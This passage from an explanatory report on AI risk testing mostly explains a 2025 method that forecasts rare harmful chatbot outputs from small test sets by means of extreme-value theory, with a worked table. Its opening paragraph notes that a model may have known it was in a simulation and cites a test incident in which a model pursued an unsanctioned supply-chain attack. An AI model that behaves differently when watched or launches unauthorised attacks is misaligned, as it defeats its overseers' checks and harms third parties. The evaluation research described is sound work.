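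AISI says the main limitation of these results is that the model may have known it was in a simulation. It thinks similar behaviour could also occur outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents, including one in its own tests in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. AISI found past incidents useful for designing tests of related failures, but it says that spotting kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

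### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

By the rule of three, a chatbot that gives no dangerous instructions in 1,000 test queries could still give them up to three million times in a billion queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to improve on this bound by measuring how close each test query came to producing a bad response.

A language model chooses its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same query can get different answers. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model produces the behaviour they are worried about. For a specific piece of text, they can calculate p from the model's own probabilities, even if the text is far too unlikely to appear in testing. For a broader kind of behaviour, they can estimate p from repeated responses.

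Jones and colleagues then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p approaches 1. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the riskiest test queries and extend it to much larger numbers of queries. In effect, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −ln p for the riskiest query by the same proportion.

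Suppose the riskiest of 100 test queries has a one in a trillion chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a billion chance. If p is the riskiest query's chance, −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 27.6 to 20.7. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
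|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 27.6 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 (tested) | 20.7 | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 15.5 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 100,000 | 11.7 | 1 in 115,000 |
| 1 million | 8.7 | 1 in 6,300 |

The testers would have seen no failures in the 1,000 queries, but they would still have good reason to worry about a much larger release.

Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts could predict whether several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, would emerge across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, a test of 10,000 queries could support forecasts for up to 10 million, but a popular chatbot handles far more. The forecasts also lack uncertainty estimates, which Jones and colleagues suggest adding. In the example, if −ln p fell by 30% instead of 25% with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of a million queries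 would have a 1 in 1,200 chance of producing the behaviour, about five times the original forecast.

The method assumes that the test queries resemble those people will send later and include enough risky ones to show how the extremes behave. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, and suggest that developers build their tests from previous use or a small trial release. Everyday chatbot questions would reveal little about agents that spend days on a hacking task. Testers can also search for queries that cause trouble, but then they must assume that their search resembles what users will do.

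A developer could reduce these problems by measuring elicitation probabilities while customers are using the model. The highest value so far would show how close the model had come to a bad response, and the fitted line would estimate how much longer the model could keep running at low risk. Updating the forecast as new queries arrive would also help if people started using the model differently. But the developer still has to decide which behaviour to measure, so the method cannot give warning of a kind of failure nobody has thought of.
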